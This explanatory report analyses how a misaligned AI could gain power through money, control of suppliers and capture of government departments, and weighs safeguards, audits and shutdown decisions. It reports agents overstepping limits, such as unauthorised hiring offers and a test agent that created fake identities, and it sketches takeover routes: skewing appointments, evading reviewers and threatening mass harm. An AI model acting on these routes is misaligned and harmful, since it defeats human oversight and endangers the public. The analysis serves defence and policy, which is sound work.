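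In 2026 Andon Labs put a Claude agent named Luna in charge of a full-sized shop. The company's founders, Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson, signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave Luna $100,000 and a corporate credit card, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). Luna planned the interior, chose the stock, advertised for staff and interviewed applicants. But it failed to schedule anyone for the opening day, and the founders had to help with the lease and permits, according to SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026).

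Luna, an AI store manager, had lost $62,000 after four months, according to Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*, which relays a *New York Times* report. But an SFGate journalist quoted by Slashdot found in September that $60,000 of the original $100,000 was left, which would mean a loss of $40,000. Luna approved every request for time off, including some that left the shop with no staff and forced it to close. It dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that people first had to remind it of a policy it had written itself. One clerk told *IEEE Spectrum*, "It's almost like I'm running the store".

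A Stockholm café managed by an agent using Google's Gemini model took in over $5,700 after opening in April. It also spent a large part of its starting budget of more than $21,000, much of it on setup, according to UNB's *AI agent runs experimental Stockholm café as experts raise concerns*.

None of these trials included a similar shop run by a human manager, who might also have lost money selling candles and board games while paying Luna's rent. The founders never expected the shop to make much money. Anthropic suspects that many of Claudius's mistakes came from training that makes models eager to help, and a misaligned AI intent on making money might not have that weakness. Claudius also improved a lot within months. The trials are therefore better evidence about the agents that took part than about future ones.

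An agent whose revenue covered its computing and other costs could keep running without a user to pay for it. Luna is far from that point, since the SFGate journalist reported that the shop's revenue was well below the cost of running the AI. Luna does not arrange its own computing either, and told Sherwood News in an interview that Andon Labs handles all of that.

Payment companies are making it easier for AI agents to spend money. *The Agent Economy*, a blog post by the software company Splunk, reports that a foundation for payments by AI agents began operating in July 2026, with Visa, Mastercard, Google and Amazon Web Services among its founding members. Easier payment removes a practical obstacle, but an agent still has to earn the money it spends.

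### Resources that nobody authorised

An AI could skip earning money by using someone else's computers without permission. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, gained access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that agents working inside AI companies "plausibly had the ability and motive" to start a minimal rogue deployment, meaning a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge. Such agents could use the developer's machines without paying for them. But the finding covers only starting a minimal deployment, which is much easier than expanding it or supporting it on rented computers.

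In the trials, agents sought resources unasked only in small ways. When an employee told Claudius that people were stealing from its fridge, it offered the employee $10 an hour to become its security officer. It had no authority to hire anyone, and the wage was below California's minimum. It backed down when another employee pointed this out. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), where Claude agents traded goods for staff, one agent offered $3 for 19 ping-pong balls as a gift to itself, but its user had given it permission to buy something for under $5.

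The agent in the UK AI Security Institute's tests took a more serious unauthorised step when it created fake identities, though it did so to complete a task. None of these agents was stockpiling money or computing power.

### Managing what other people own

Luna owns nothing. Andon Labs holds the lease and, as Fortune (2026) reports, formally employs the staff. But Luna decides much of what the shop sells and when people work, because its owners let it.

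The same arrangement can involve far larger sums. UBS manages $4.8 trillion for its clients, about 0.9% of the personal wealth in its own statistics. Clients brought that money, so UBS did not have to earn it through 19 doublings. An AI could likewise manage $5 trillion if 10,000 organisations each trusted it with $500 million. The obstacles to rapid growth would then matter less, though the AI would still have to win the clients.

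Managing a large sum of money does not by itself give control, as the example of UBS shows. UBS's clients can withdraw their money, regulators supervise the bank, and many employees would have to cooperate in any large-scale abuse. An AI manager would be more dangerous if it made most of the decisions itself and its clients no longer had staff who could take over the work again.

Managing assets also does not require legal personhood, the status that allows people and companies to own property and sign contracts. AI systems do not have this status, and some American states have passed laws to deny it to them. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) lists Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. It adds that Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed a similar bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026.

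According to an analysis from the Ohio Legislature, H.B. 469, a state bill that had not become law, would bar an AI from owning, controlling or holding title to property. It would also bar an AI from being a director, officer or manager of a company. The bill would attribute any assets associated with an AI to the person responsible for developing, deploying or operating it.

A law like this would stop an AI from openly owning property, but a company could still have a human manager who approved whatever the AI recommended. The ban on controlling property might cover that, but a court would have to decide when advice became control. The rule about responsible persons is more useful because it gives the authorities someone to question or sue, but that person might be unable to run the business without the AI.

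### When every supplier uses the same AI

A supplier's power depends on how much its customers would lose by leaving. Spare capacity normally reduces that loss. Suppose ten companies distribute a country's food, and each could deliver 14% of normal demand. If one fails, the other nine can still deliver 126%, so nobody needs to go short. The country is well prepared by the usual standards of harm tolerance.

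Now suppose all ten companies use the same AI to order stock, plan routes and pay farmers, and none can operate without it. They have different owners, warehouses and lorries, but if the AI stopped cooperating, usable capacity would fall from 140% to zero. If only seven depended on it, the other three could deliver 42%. Buying more lorries for the seven would not help, because the same AI would be directing them.

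A misaligned AI that ran most of a country's food deliveries could gain power without interrupting them. A government that expected to lose most of its food supply if it restricted the AI or switched it off would hesitate to do either. The AI would not even need to make a threat, because officials could work out the consequences for themselves.

Each company might have had sensible reasons to adopt the AI. Petersson told Fortune that he expects AI-first companies with no human staff to undercut existing firms. A distributor that kept human planners as a backup would pay them every year while its competitors saved the money, but the whole country would benefit from the backup in an emergency. Price competition can therefore remove alternatives to the AI even if everyone would prefer to keep some.

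Complete dependence of this kind still seems far off. In September 2026, Andon Labs announced Pion, an agent "designed to run any company fully autonomously", but Slashdot describes it as a research preview with a waiting list. Petersson himself told the *New York Times* that Luna's shop proved businesses should not give AI full control. A more reliable agent would make that choice harder, because companies would have less reason to keep people who could replace it.

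### Could existing controls stop it?

Banks check the identity of people and companies that open accounts. These checks would obstruct an AI that had escaped from its developer and was using false names. But they would do little to stop an AI that worked through a legitimate company, because the bank would correctly identify the company. Luna's credit card, for example, belonged to Andon Labs.

Freezing accounts has a similar limitation. A bank that found an escaped AI's account could freeze it, and card networks could refuse the AI's purchases. But if an AI managed money for 10,000 organisations, freezing all of it would stop those organisations from paying wages and bills. Removing the AI's access and leaving the owners in control of their accounts would be better, but it would only work if the owners had people, or a different system, ready to take over.

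Competition law is about market power, but authorities might measure the wrong thing. One standard measure of concentration is the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of all the firms' market shares in per cent. Ten food distributors with equal shares give:

10 × 10² = 1,000

This suggests a fairly competitive market. But if all ten companies depend on one AI, that AI has a 100% share of the decisions, and the index is 100² = 10,000, its highest possible value. If seven companies use one AI and the other three each use a different one, the index is 70² + 3 × 10² = 5,200. To see this concentration, an authority would need to know which AI each company depends on as well as who owns the company. Competition law also generally allows a firm to become dominant by offering a better product, and a misaligned AI could become dominant that way.

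A direct limit on concentration would be more effective. Suppose regulators barred any AI from running more than 30% of the country's distribution capacity. If an AI at the limit failed or refused to cooperate, the remaining companies could still deliver 98% of normal demand (70% of the original 140%). Without spare capacity, they could deliver only 70%. Spare capacity can therefore reduce an AI's power, provided that most of it does not depend on that AI.

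This assumes that the AIs running the other companies are independent. Products with different names may use the same underlying model, so regulators would have to apply the limit to models rather than brands. Separate misaligned AIs might also cooperate, as Lukas Finnveden worried in the debate about *AI 2027*. And the limit would be unpopular in ordinary times, because some companies would have to use a slower or more expensive system to protect against something that had not happened.

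### The case for letting AI systems own property

Some people think economically powerful AIs should be given property rights. They argue that an AI could pursue goals that humans do not share without breaking the law. People also have conflicting goals and want more resources, but they mostly trade, compromise and go to court instead of robbing each other. AIs might accept the legal system for similar reasons, especially if it protected what they had earned.

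A simple comparison shows when this would work. Let V be the value to the AI of controlling everything, and p the chance that an attempt to seize control succeeds. Let T be the value it expects from continuing to trade peacefully. If a failed attempt leaves it with nothing, trading is the better choice when:

T > p × V

Suppose a successful takeover (V) is worth 100 to an AI and peaceful trade (T) is worth 10. The AI then has a reason to attempt a takeover only if its chance of success is above 10%. If it expects a 50% chance that humans will confiscate its property, T falls to 5, and any chance above 5% is enough. Secure property rights would therefore make a takeover less attractive to an AI that would probably fail. The Regulatory Review criticises the state laws against AI personhood for closing the question permanently. Legislators in those states would have to change the law before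 they could offer an AI such rights.

The argument is weaker once society depends on the AI. If dependence raised the chance of a successful takeover to 60%, peaceful trade would have to be worth more than 60 to the AI. Property rights could even increase this dependence, since the AI could buy companies in its own name instead of working through human owners.

Supporters can reply that other AIs and humans with property would want to defend the legal system, which would keep p low. This is more convincing if wealth is spread among many AIs than if one AI has most of it. They can also point out that an AI with modest aims would gain little by taking everything, so V might be only slightly higher than T. But people obey the law partly because no individual can defeat everyone else, and a much more capable AI might be able to.

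Supporters are right that an AI could grow richer without taking over. If it owned 1% of the world's wealth, governments could still tax and regulate it, and courts could still rule against it. In the food example, the government's freedom to act would depend on how many distributors could deliver without the AI, whether or not the AI owned any of them.

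## How could an AI gain control of institutions that keep working?

A government department takes its direction from ministers and laws, but its staff decide much of what that means in practice. They choose which facts reach the minister, draft the options the minister chooses from, handle routine cases and recommend people for jobs. An AI system that took over enough of this work could direct the department while the minister kept the office and the power to sign decisions.

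*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts such a loss of influence as permanent only if people have no realistic way left to restore it. So a department where AI does nearly all the work is not permanently captured if people could still take the work back.

### How control could move through a department

The US Department of Transportation (DOT) writes safety rules for aircraft, gas pipelines and freight trains. Its leaders plan to have Google's Gemini draft such rules, according to Salon's *Trump administration plans to write regulations using AI* (2026), which draws on agency records and interviews with six staff members. Nothing suggests that Gemini is misaligned. The stages below combine existing government practices with an imagined future in which the DOT's AI has its own goals.

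An AI would begin by reading on officials' behalf. American agencies must generally publish a proposed rule and consider the public's comments, which can number in the hundreds of thousands or even millions, so an AI that summarises them saves much work. British officials used a tool called Consult to do this for a review of the water industry. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?*, reports the government's claim that Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses into themes in about two hours for £240, after which experts spent 22 hours checking the results. Those 22 hours amount to about 1.6 seconds per response, so the experts cannot have read them all closely. They would notice a nonsensical theme, but they could easily miss an important objection that the AI had filed under a dull heading.

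The AI then drafts the rule. Gregory Zerzan, the DOT's general counsel, told colleagues that getting a draft out of Gemini should take no more than 20 minutes. He wanted rules to go from an idea to a complete draft, ready for White House review, in 30 days. "We want good enough," he said, according to meeting notes. At 20 minutes each, one employee could produce 120 drafts in a 40-hour week. If a specialist needed a week to check each draft properly, the department would need 120 specialists to keep up with that employee. *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans* (Ascher, 2026) reports that officials apparently expect AI to do 80–90% of the rule-writing, and that staff fear they will merely proofread. Proofreading would catch a wrong date, but it wouldn't reveal that the AI had left out an option.

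Next, the AI handles decisions that seem too small for senior staff, such as exempting a company from a minor requirement. Edwards (2026), in *Cameron Stanley*, reports that the Pentagon is testing AI agents on parts of its process for authorising software. The agents are meant to spare people from typing long compliance documents. But an agent that prepared those documents for new AI systems could influence which ones the Pentagon adopted.

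An AI could also gain control by influencing appointments, though this is more speculative. Suppose the DOT's AI ranks applicants for senior jobs and quietly favours people who rarely question it. All of them are qualified, so nobody objects. At the start, 50 of the department's 100 senior officials are sceptical of the AI. If 10% of officials leave each year and every replacement trusts the AI, about 17 sceptics remain after ten years (50 × 0.9¹⁰). The process would take years unless a new administration replaced many officials at once.

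Finally, the AI reaches the bodies that review the department, which could start with AI-written reports. Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate reports for Congress, which oversees the Pentagon (Hale, 2026). Legislatures are adopting AI too, and Brazil's lower house is making it easier for staff to use Claude, Gemini and GPT (Stokel-Walker). If the DOT used AI to write its reports to Congress and a congressional aide asked the same model to summarise them, one AI would both write the evidence and interpret it, as in the example of the grid operator and its regulator.

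The stages could happen in a different order, and people could stop the process at any of them. But they would have little reason to stop it while the AI did good work, just as they would have little reason to dismiss the trusted adviser that lies only when it matters.

### How much governments already use AI

The Pentagon has adopted AI very quickly. Its chief technology officer, Emil Michael, said in May 2026 that about 1.5 million personnel were using AI, up from roughly 80,000 a year earlier, according to Smith (2026) in *Pentagon AI User Base Hits 1.5M as Battlefield Integration Accelerates*. The main platform, GenAI.mil, opened in December 2025 and had more than a million users within two months, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Adds ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*. By July it supported more than 100,000 custom agents. The latest figure, from September, is more than 2 million users in one week, according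 to Graham (2026) in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*. Demand explains only part of this growth. Collins (2026), in *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation*, writes that the Pentagon mandated the platform's use and placed technical experts in operational units to speed up adoption.

These numbers measure how many people use AI, not how many decisions depend on it. A soldier who asks for help with an email counts as much as a general who asks for a battle plan. But Michael's plans go well beyond office work. He described fighting systems as the department's main focus and wants AI to help troops decide faster, which would leave them less time to question its recommendations.

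Irish departments have been more cautious. According to The Irish Times' *Government departments are using AI* (2026), Ireland's transport department prohibits staff from using AI to draft answers to parliamentary questions. Staff may use AI for first drafts of some other documents but must review, edit and approve the final versions. The health department allows generative AI for official work only when there is an approved case for it. In August, *Government departments deny using AI to answer questions from TDs* (Hosford, 2026) reported that civil servants still could not use AI to generate answers to members of parliament or the media.

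These are the departments' own accounts, and staff may break the rules unnoticed. But the difference between the two transport departments suggests that governments with access to similar technology can make different choices about it.

### Gradual disempowerment

Officials at the DOT could also lose control to an AI that had no wish for power. Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe this possibility in the January 2025 paper *Gradual Disempowerment*, arguing that institutions have served people partly because the institutions needed them. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and civil servants, companies need workers, and a culture needs people to create it and pass it on. As AI takes over these roles, people lose their wages and the leverage of being able to strike, refuse an order or leave. In *Position*, a version for the 2025 machine-learning conference ICML, they argue that incremental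 progress in AI would be enough to create this risk, without any coordinated attempt to gain power.

The losses could reinforce one another. A state that raised its money by taxing AI companies would have less reason to listen to its citizens, and citizens without wages would have less money to spend on politics. If AI also produced most news and entertainment, people might come to see it as normal that they no longer made important decisions.

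An AI could begin to gain control while people still hold the jobs. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) argues that people will first have to compete with teams of humans and AI assistants, and only later with autonomous agents. A team might win because it was faster, even if its work reflected human values less well. At the DOT, a lawyer who let Gemini decide the substance of 20 rules would look more productive than a colleague who thought carefully about one.

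Competition between countries adds to the pressure. Graham reports that the Pentagon's top AI officer answered calls for a slowdown in AI development by saying that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach".

Deliberate capture by a misaligned AI would look similar from outside, but it differs in ways that affect how people should respond.

| | Gradual disempowerment | Deliberate capture |
|---|---|---|
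| Driving force | Competition and convenience | A misaligned AI's plan |
| Role of deception | Unnecessary | Usually essential |
| Likely response to a new safeguard | People weaken it because it is slow or expensive | The AI looks for a way round it |
| Warning sign | People can no longer do the work themselves | The AI's errors tend to increase its own power |

Each process could help the other. Gradual delegation would give a misaligned AI access to files, budgets and staff that it would otherwise have to obtain by deception. A misaligned AI could speed up delegation by advising the DOT to stop training rule writers, or by making work done without AI look slow and expensive. Investigators might struggle to tell which process was under way, since both produce a department that cannot function without its AI.

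### Would everyone lose power?

*Gradual Disempowerment* has drawn criticism from people who take other AI risks seriously. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes, accepts that most people could lose power but doubts that everyone would. It argues that even if nobody earned wages, people would still own capital and receive income from it. If AIs earned wages, governments could tax those wages at more than 50%. Human consumers would also still influence which films, ideas and products succeeded.

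The essay also asks how the leaders of the main governments and AI companies could lose power if their AIs were aligned. There are perhaps a few dozen of these leaders, few enough to coordinate, and they could ask truthful AI systems whether they were about to lose control. The essay's rough guess is that all humans losing power despite aligned AI is a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

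Defenders of the thesis reply that a company that insisted on keeping people in charge might lose to one that let its AI do whatever made the company strongest. Critics respond that the more cautious company could tell an aligned AI to compete just as hard and let people decide how to use the proceeds. The disagreement is partly about whether keeping people in charge puts a company at a large, permanent disadvantage or a small, temporary one.

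These objections are much weaker if the AI is misaligned, as the essay acknowledges. A transport secretary cannot rely on an AI to warn her that she is losing control if the AI lies to her about it. But the essay also argues that a gradual process gives people time to understand the problem and respond, and this point applies more widely.

A different objection comes from sociology. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that scenarios of gradual disempowerment include feedback that worsens it but omit feedback that would slow it. People who saw their influence shrinking would organise and resist, so the trend might stop, reverse or lead to serious conflict. Conflict could even begin before the most advanced AI arrived, because people act on their expectations, just as customers who expect a bank to fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money.

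The Irish restrictions are a mild example of the resistance Jedlička has in mind. However, such resistance depends on people noticing what is happening. Many workers would notice losing their jobs, but few people outside the DOT would notice if its AI stopped presenting certain options.

### Capture by industries and elected leaders

People have often gained control of institutions without changing their formal structure. The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries tend to get the regulation they want, because a few firms with much to gain organise more easily than millions of consumers who each lose a little. In one test, he found that the weight limits American states set for trucks in the early 1930s tended to be looser where farmers used many trucks and stricter where trucks threatened the railways more.

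Later events did not always fit this theory. Congress deregulated airlines in 1978 and trucking in 1980 over the objections of many established firms. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss argue that researchers often diagnose capture on weak evidence and that governments can limit capture. A regulator may agree with an industry because the regulator has been captured or because the industry is right.

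James Kwak's chapter in the same book describes what he calls cultural capture, in which officials may adopt an industry's outlook because they respect its people and spend time with them, even if nobody offers them a bribe or a job. An AI that wrote an agency's briefings could shape the officials' outlook more directly. The comparison is limited because industries usually capture one agency on one subject, and journalists can look for capture by asking who profits. A misaligned AI might benefit in ways journalists would not think to check.

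Elected leaders have used legal means to capture whole governments. The political scientist Nancy Bermeo found in *On Democratic Backsliding* (2016) that traditional military coups and blatant election-day fraud had become less common since the Cold War. Elected leaders now more often weaken courts, the media and the opposition one step at a time, using referendums and friendly legislatures. The 2025 report from V-Dem, a Swedish research institute that rates democracies, counted 45 countries becoming more autocratic. Of these, 27 had been democracies when the decline began, and only nine still were at the end of 2024.

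Many declines in democracy reverse. *When autocratization is reversed* (2025), by Marina Nord and colleagues, found that 52% of declines from 1900 to 2023 turned into recoveries. Over the last 30 years the share was 73%, and about 90% of all the recoveries restored or exceeded the earlier level of democracy. But Matías Bianchi, Nic Cheeseman and Jennifer Cyr argued in the *Journal of Democracy* in 2025 that most of the recent recoveries did not last.

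These recoveries depended on people whom the leader could not fully control, such as judges, voters and soldiers. Leaders also grow old and fall out with their allies. An AI would not age, and if it did officials' work itself, officials could not obstruct it by refusing orders. Capture by an AI might therefore last longer than the historical record suggests. But the leaders in these cases began with an electoral mandate and legal powers. An AI would have neither, so it would have to act through people who had them.

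### The East India Company in Bengal

In August 1765 the Mughal emperor Shah Alam II officially appointed the East India Company, a British trading company, as his tax collector for Bengal, Bihar and Orissa. In return for this right to collect revenue, called the *diwani*, the Company promised him 2.6 million rupees a year. He kept his throne, and the nawab, who ruled the province under him, kept his court and formal responsibility for criminal justice. Indian officials continued to collect the taxes for several years under a deputy, Muhammad Reza Khan.

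This apparent institutional capture followed two military victories. In 1757 the Company defeated the nawab's army at Plassey, helped by a conspiracy that included one of his commanders and powerful bankers. In 1764 it defeated the forces of the emperor, the ruler of Awadh and a deposed nawab at Buxar. Trade had given the Company money, fortified settlements and local partners. The Company then used its army to gain the revenue rights, and used the revenue to pay for more soldiers.

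The case suggests that an attacker may prefer working institutions to ruined ones, since the Company needed functioning tax offices. It is poor evidence that an attacker can easily gain control without force. If the Company had lost at Buxar, it might have remained a rich merchant with some political influence. An AI might likewise need some means of coercion to turn its wealth or access into control, and defences against force could matter at that point.

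The Company was also made up of people, whom other people could discipline. The British Parliament began to regulate the Company's government in India in 1773, and the Crown took over its territories in 1858. These changes brought the Company under control, but neither returned power to the people of Bengal.

### Safeguards when the reviewer uses the same AI

Democracies already have safeguards against officials who abuse their positions. An AI could weaken these safeguards without abolishing them if both a government department and the people who oversee it depended on that AI.

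Separation of powers is one such safeguard. American courts can strike down a DOT rule that is arbitrary or badly explained, and Ascher notes that they often search rules closely for errors of fact or logic. But a court examines the reasons the agency gives, and an AI could write good reasons for a rule whose real purpose was different. Courts also review only the rules someone challenges. If the affected company, its lawyers and the judge's clerks all used the same model to check a rule, they might all miss the same problem.

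Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, told Zershaaneh Qureshi in an interview recorded in December 2025 that she supports giving several branches of government access to the best AI systems. This would help legislatures and courts keep up with the executive. But if every branch chose the same model, these legally separate branches would all depend on it for advice.

Independent auditors could reconstruct a random sample of decisions from the original records. If the AI had distorted 5% of the DOT's exemptions, a sample of 60 would contain at least one distorted case about 95% of the time (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). If it had distorted only one in a thousand, the chance would be about 6%, so auditors should also check every decision that affects the AI's own power. They need to be able to recognise a bad exemption without the AI's help. If the same AI selected the sample and summarised the files, a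 larger sample would not make the audit more reliable.

Whistleblowers can notice a problem without consulting an AI. The six staff members who spoke about the DOT's plan revealed information that the department had not announced. But automation leaves fewer potential witnesses, and those who remain may see only finished drafts. Someone must also act on what witnesses reveal. In *AI 2027*, a leaked memo leads to an oversight committee, which then votes to keep using the suspect AI.

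Human approval means little if reviewers accept whatever the AI recommends. The DOT could test reviewers by occasionally giving them deliberately flawed recommendations and counting how many they reject. It could also have a team write several rules a year without AI. If the team could no longer do this, the department would have no way to replace an AI draft it rejected, so its right to reject drafts would mean little.

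AI systems from different developers would help only if people used them independently. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that GenAI.mil now includes models from three companies. This should make it easier for the Pentagon to stop using one that proves untrustworthy. But someone can still write a report with Gemini without anyone asking ChatGPT to check it. To provide a useful check, a second model would need to work from the original records without seeing the first model's conclusions, avoid colluding with it, and report to someone with the authority to act.

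Outside checks can catch expensive mistakes. In Estonia, a member of the public built an AI tool that looks for errors in draft laws, and it found a flaw that let online casinos avoid tax. Stokel-Walker puts the lost revenue at about €2 million a month. No AI had tried to hide this flaw, so finding it was probably easier than exposing a deliberate deception. The tool's creator also did not need the government's permission to read the law. Outsiders could check the DOT's published rules in the same way, but they would not normally see its internal briefings, the options its AI left out or the shortlists for its senior jobs.

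## Can physical resilience help indirectly against a non-destructive takeover?

Stockpiles and backup power might help people resist an AI that is quietly steering a government department, although they do nothing to expose it. An AI that controls some institutions may turn to threats if others refuse to cooperate. People who discover what it is doing may want to switch it off. In both cases, the outcome depends partly on how much physical damage society can bear. Defenders of resilience can also argue that it deters takeover attempts and prevents crises in which leaders gain emergency powers.

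### Threats of mass harm

Suppose an AI kills 1% of the world's population, about 80 million people, and threatens to kill more unless governments obey it. It might gain control this way even if it couldn't defeat their armies, because the governments may be too frightened to resist.

A government facing such a threat has to compare two losses. Let D be the harm if the AI carries out the threat, q the chance that it would do so, and K the harm from giving in. If giving in reliably prevents the attack, the government does better to refuse when:

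q × D < K

Suppose the harm from giving in, K, is 20 on a scale where 100 is the worst possible outcome, and the government thinks the probability that the AI will carry out its threat, q, is 50%. If the harm from the attack, D, is 60, the expected harm from refusing is 30, so giving in looks better. If air filters, vaccines and food stores cut D to 30, the expected harm from refusing falls to 15, and refusing is better. The government should also count the harm from later demands in K, since an AI that succeeds once can threaten again.

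Resilience could also spoil the demonstration. An AI that tried to kill 80 million people and killed one million would have revealed its hostility and shown that society could withstand its attack.

These benefits require protection against many kinds of attack, because the AI can choose which one to threaten. It might use biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, poison food and water, or hack cars. Suppose it could cause a pandemic that does 60 points of harm or a long blackout that does 50. If the government reduces the harm from a pandemic to 15 but neglects the power grid, the AI can threaten a blackout instead. The expected harm is then 25, and the government still gives in. With these figures, the government can refuse only if every attack the AI could make would do less than 40 points of harm.

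Nuclear weapons are especially hard to protect against, since food stores could feed survivors but not shield a city from the explosion. National stockpiles would also not help if the AI threatened a leader's family or reputation.

Physical resilience can help against a takeover that began with capture if it is broad enough. An AI that had captured a finance ministry might need threats to stop a court from ordering its removal, much as the East India Company needed an army to win control of Bengal. Officials would be more willing to enforce the court's order if the country could withstand the AI's retaliation.

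### Making a shutdown affordable

People who discovered a capture in time might want to shut the AI down, even if that meant cutting off shared networks or electricity. Gruetzemacher distinguishes resilience that keeps it possible to regain control from resilience that helps society bear its own containment measures.

He argues that an AI operating worldwide would need data centres, networks, power, factories and robots, and that people can regain control only if they can take these away without the AI's cooperation. He suggests robots that stop working unless human-controlled infrastructure regularly authorises them, with the check built into the hardware so that software cannot override it. Power stations and grids would have physical shutdown controls that a cyberattack could not bypass, and restarting them would require two people with physical credentials. These are security measures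 rather than harm tolerance, because they preserve human control.

Harm tolerance matters because containment does damage. The mildest measures in Gruetzemacher's framework affect at most one data centre. More serious incidents require shutting down whole cloud regions, cutting networks and disabling robots. In the most extreme cases, governments would shut down power and production over wide areas, which could disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people. Gruetzemacher worries that leaders might not order such a shutdown even when they should, so he wants to reduce the harm it would do beforehand.

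Gruetzemacher prioritizes food, medicines and power. He writes that food is probably the easiest place to start, because researchers have already studied how to feed people after a global catastrophe, though no state has acted on their findings. He also raises the danger to medical supply chains and to cold countries that could lose natural gas in winter, but leaves the details to later work. The US Department of Homeland Security is responsible for this kind of resilience, but Gruetzemacher says it is unclear to the public whether its plans would cope with a nationwide loss of infrastructure.

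A simple rule shows how such preparations could change a decision. Let p be the probability that an AI is about to take over, L the loss if it succeeds, and C the cost of a shutdown that would certainly stop it. Waiting has an expected loss of p × L, and a shutdown costs C whether or not the danger was real. A shutdown is therefore worth ordering when:

p > C / L

Suppose L is 100, investigators need five weeks to remove the AI, and each week of shutdown does 6 points of harm to an unprepared country. C is then 30, and leaders should order a shutdown only if they think a takeover is more than 30% likely. If local power supplies and stores of food and medicine reduce the harm to 2 points a week, C is 10 and the threshold falls to 10%. An estimated 20% chance of takeover would therefore justify a shutdown in the prepared country but not in the unprepared one.

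The length of the shutdown matters because restoring services too early could restart the AI. Gruetzemacher gives the example of an AI that hides pieces of itself on people's devices, along with a program that revives it when the news suggests containment is ending. A country with only a week's food might have to reconnect before investigators had finished.

A low threshold also means more false alarms. If leaders ordered a shutdown whenever the probability of a takeover was just over 10%, nearly nine in ten shutdowns would be unnecessary. The rule allows this because a takeover would do ten times as much harm as a shutdown. Voters might not accept so many unnecessary shutdowns, and a leader might ignore a third warning after two false alarms.

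The rule also needs adjusting because a shutdown might fail. If it works with probability s, the condition becomes:

p > C / (s × L)

With s at 50%, the thresholds double to 60% for the unprepared country and 20% for the prepared one. With s at 25%, the unprepared country's threshold is 120%, so it should never order the shutdown. The prepared country should still order it if p is above 40%. Gruetzemacher's security measures raise s, and his stores of food and medicine lower C.

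Backup power can lower both C and the chance that a shutdown works. Suppose new generators cut C from 30 to 10, but data centres share them, so the chance that a shutdown works falls from 90% to 30%. The threshold stays at 33%. Backup power for hospitals and water pumps therefore helps only if people can cut off the data centres separately.

For an AI that has already spread around the world, s may be low and C very high. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) assessed three responses that the United States might attempt alone and at short notice: damaging electronics with high-altitude nuclear explosions, shutting down the internet, and releasing specialised AI tools to fight the rogue AI. He concluded that existing tools were unlikely to be reliable, that governments should plan and coordinate before a crisis, and that prevention mattered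 most.

Vermeer also warned that the nuclear option would be counterproductive if the AI recovered from it better than people did. Resilience could help people recover, but it would not make the weapon more effective against the AI. He did not assess more local measures, such as cutting power to data centres, which would do less damage and could be enough if people acted before the AI spread.

### Deterring an AI that weighs its chances

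If society could withstand a shutdown, that might also discourage an AI from attempting a takeover. Gruetzemacher argues that resilience makes a takeover harder to plan and makes the threat of a shutdown more credible, much as Vitalik Buterin argues that pandemic defences would deter a biological attack.

But making violence less likely to succeed may only lead the AI to choose capture. To deter a capture, resilience has to reduce the capture's own chance of success, and it can do this only through the shutdown. People must discover the capture, leaders must order the shutdown, and the shutdown must work. If the probabilities of these steps are d, a and s, and the capture would otherwise succeed 40% of the time, its chance of success becomes:

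40% × (1 − d × a × s)

As in the case for property rights, an AI that values control at 100 and its prospects without a takeover at 30 will attempt the capture only if its chance of success is above 30%.

| People discover the capture (d) | Leaders order a shutdown (a) | The shutdown works (s) | The capture succeeds | Is the AI deterred? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 80% | 37% | No |
| 50% | 90% | 80% | 26% | Yes |
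| 10% | 90% | 80% | 37% | No |

In the second row, food stores and other preparations make leaders much more willing to order a shutdown than in the first, and this deters the AI. In the third row, leaders are just as willing as in the second, but they rarely discover the capture in time, so their willingness makes almost no difference. In that case, better auditors would deter the AI more than extra food stores would.

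Some AIs would be hard to deter even then. Gruetzemacher points out that a system that knows its developer will soon replace it may take large risks because it has little to lose. *Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI*, an online essay, describes a hypothetical model that flees rather than design its own successor, which it considers too dangerous because it might fail to pass on its goals. If the value of not attempting a takeover fell from 30 to 5, none of the probabilities in the table would deter the AI.

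Deterrence also requires the AI to know about the preparations and believe that leaders would use them. Governments would have to publicise their ability to survive a shutdown without revealing how to defeat it.

### Crises and emergency powers

About nine in ten constitutions contain explicit provisions for emergencies, which can give leaders unusual powers. A misaligned AI could benefit by advising the leader who held those powers or by running the emergency response itself. If physical resilience prevented a shock from becoming an emergency, the AI would have fewer such opportunities.

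The historical evidence on emergency powers concerns human leaders. In *Autocratization by Decree*, Lührmann and Rooney (2020) found in data on 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 that democracies were 75% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. If the risk in an ordinary year were a hypothetical 4%, it would be 7% under an emergency.

The estimate is not very stable. An earlier version, *When Democracy has a Fever* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2019), gave 59% for the same number of countries and the same years. It also compared a state of emergency to a fever, which can be a symptom of illness. Some of these democracies were probably in trouble already, so emergency powers may have caused only part of the difference.

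Natural disasters do not generally have the same effect. In *Political Consequences of Natural Disasters*, Rydén, Povitkina and colleagues (2024) compared each country's democracy scores across years, using data on 170 countries from 1960 to 2019 and allowing for worldwide trends. In years with at least one disaster, freedom of expression was 0.021 higher on a scale from 0 to 1, and a broader measure of electoral democracy was 0.013 higher. These small gains were short-lived.

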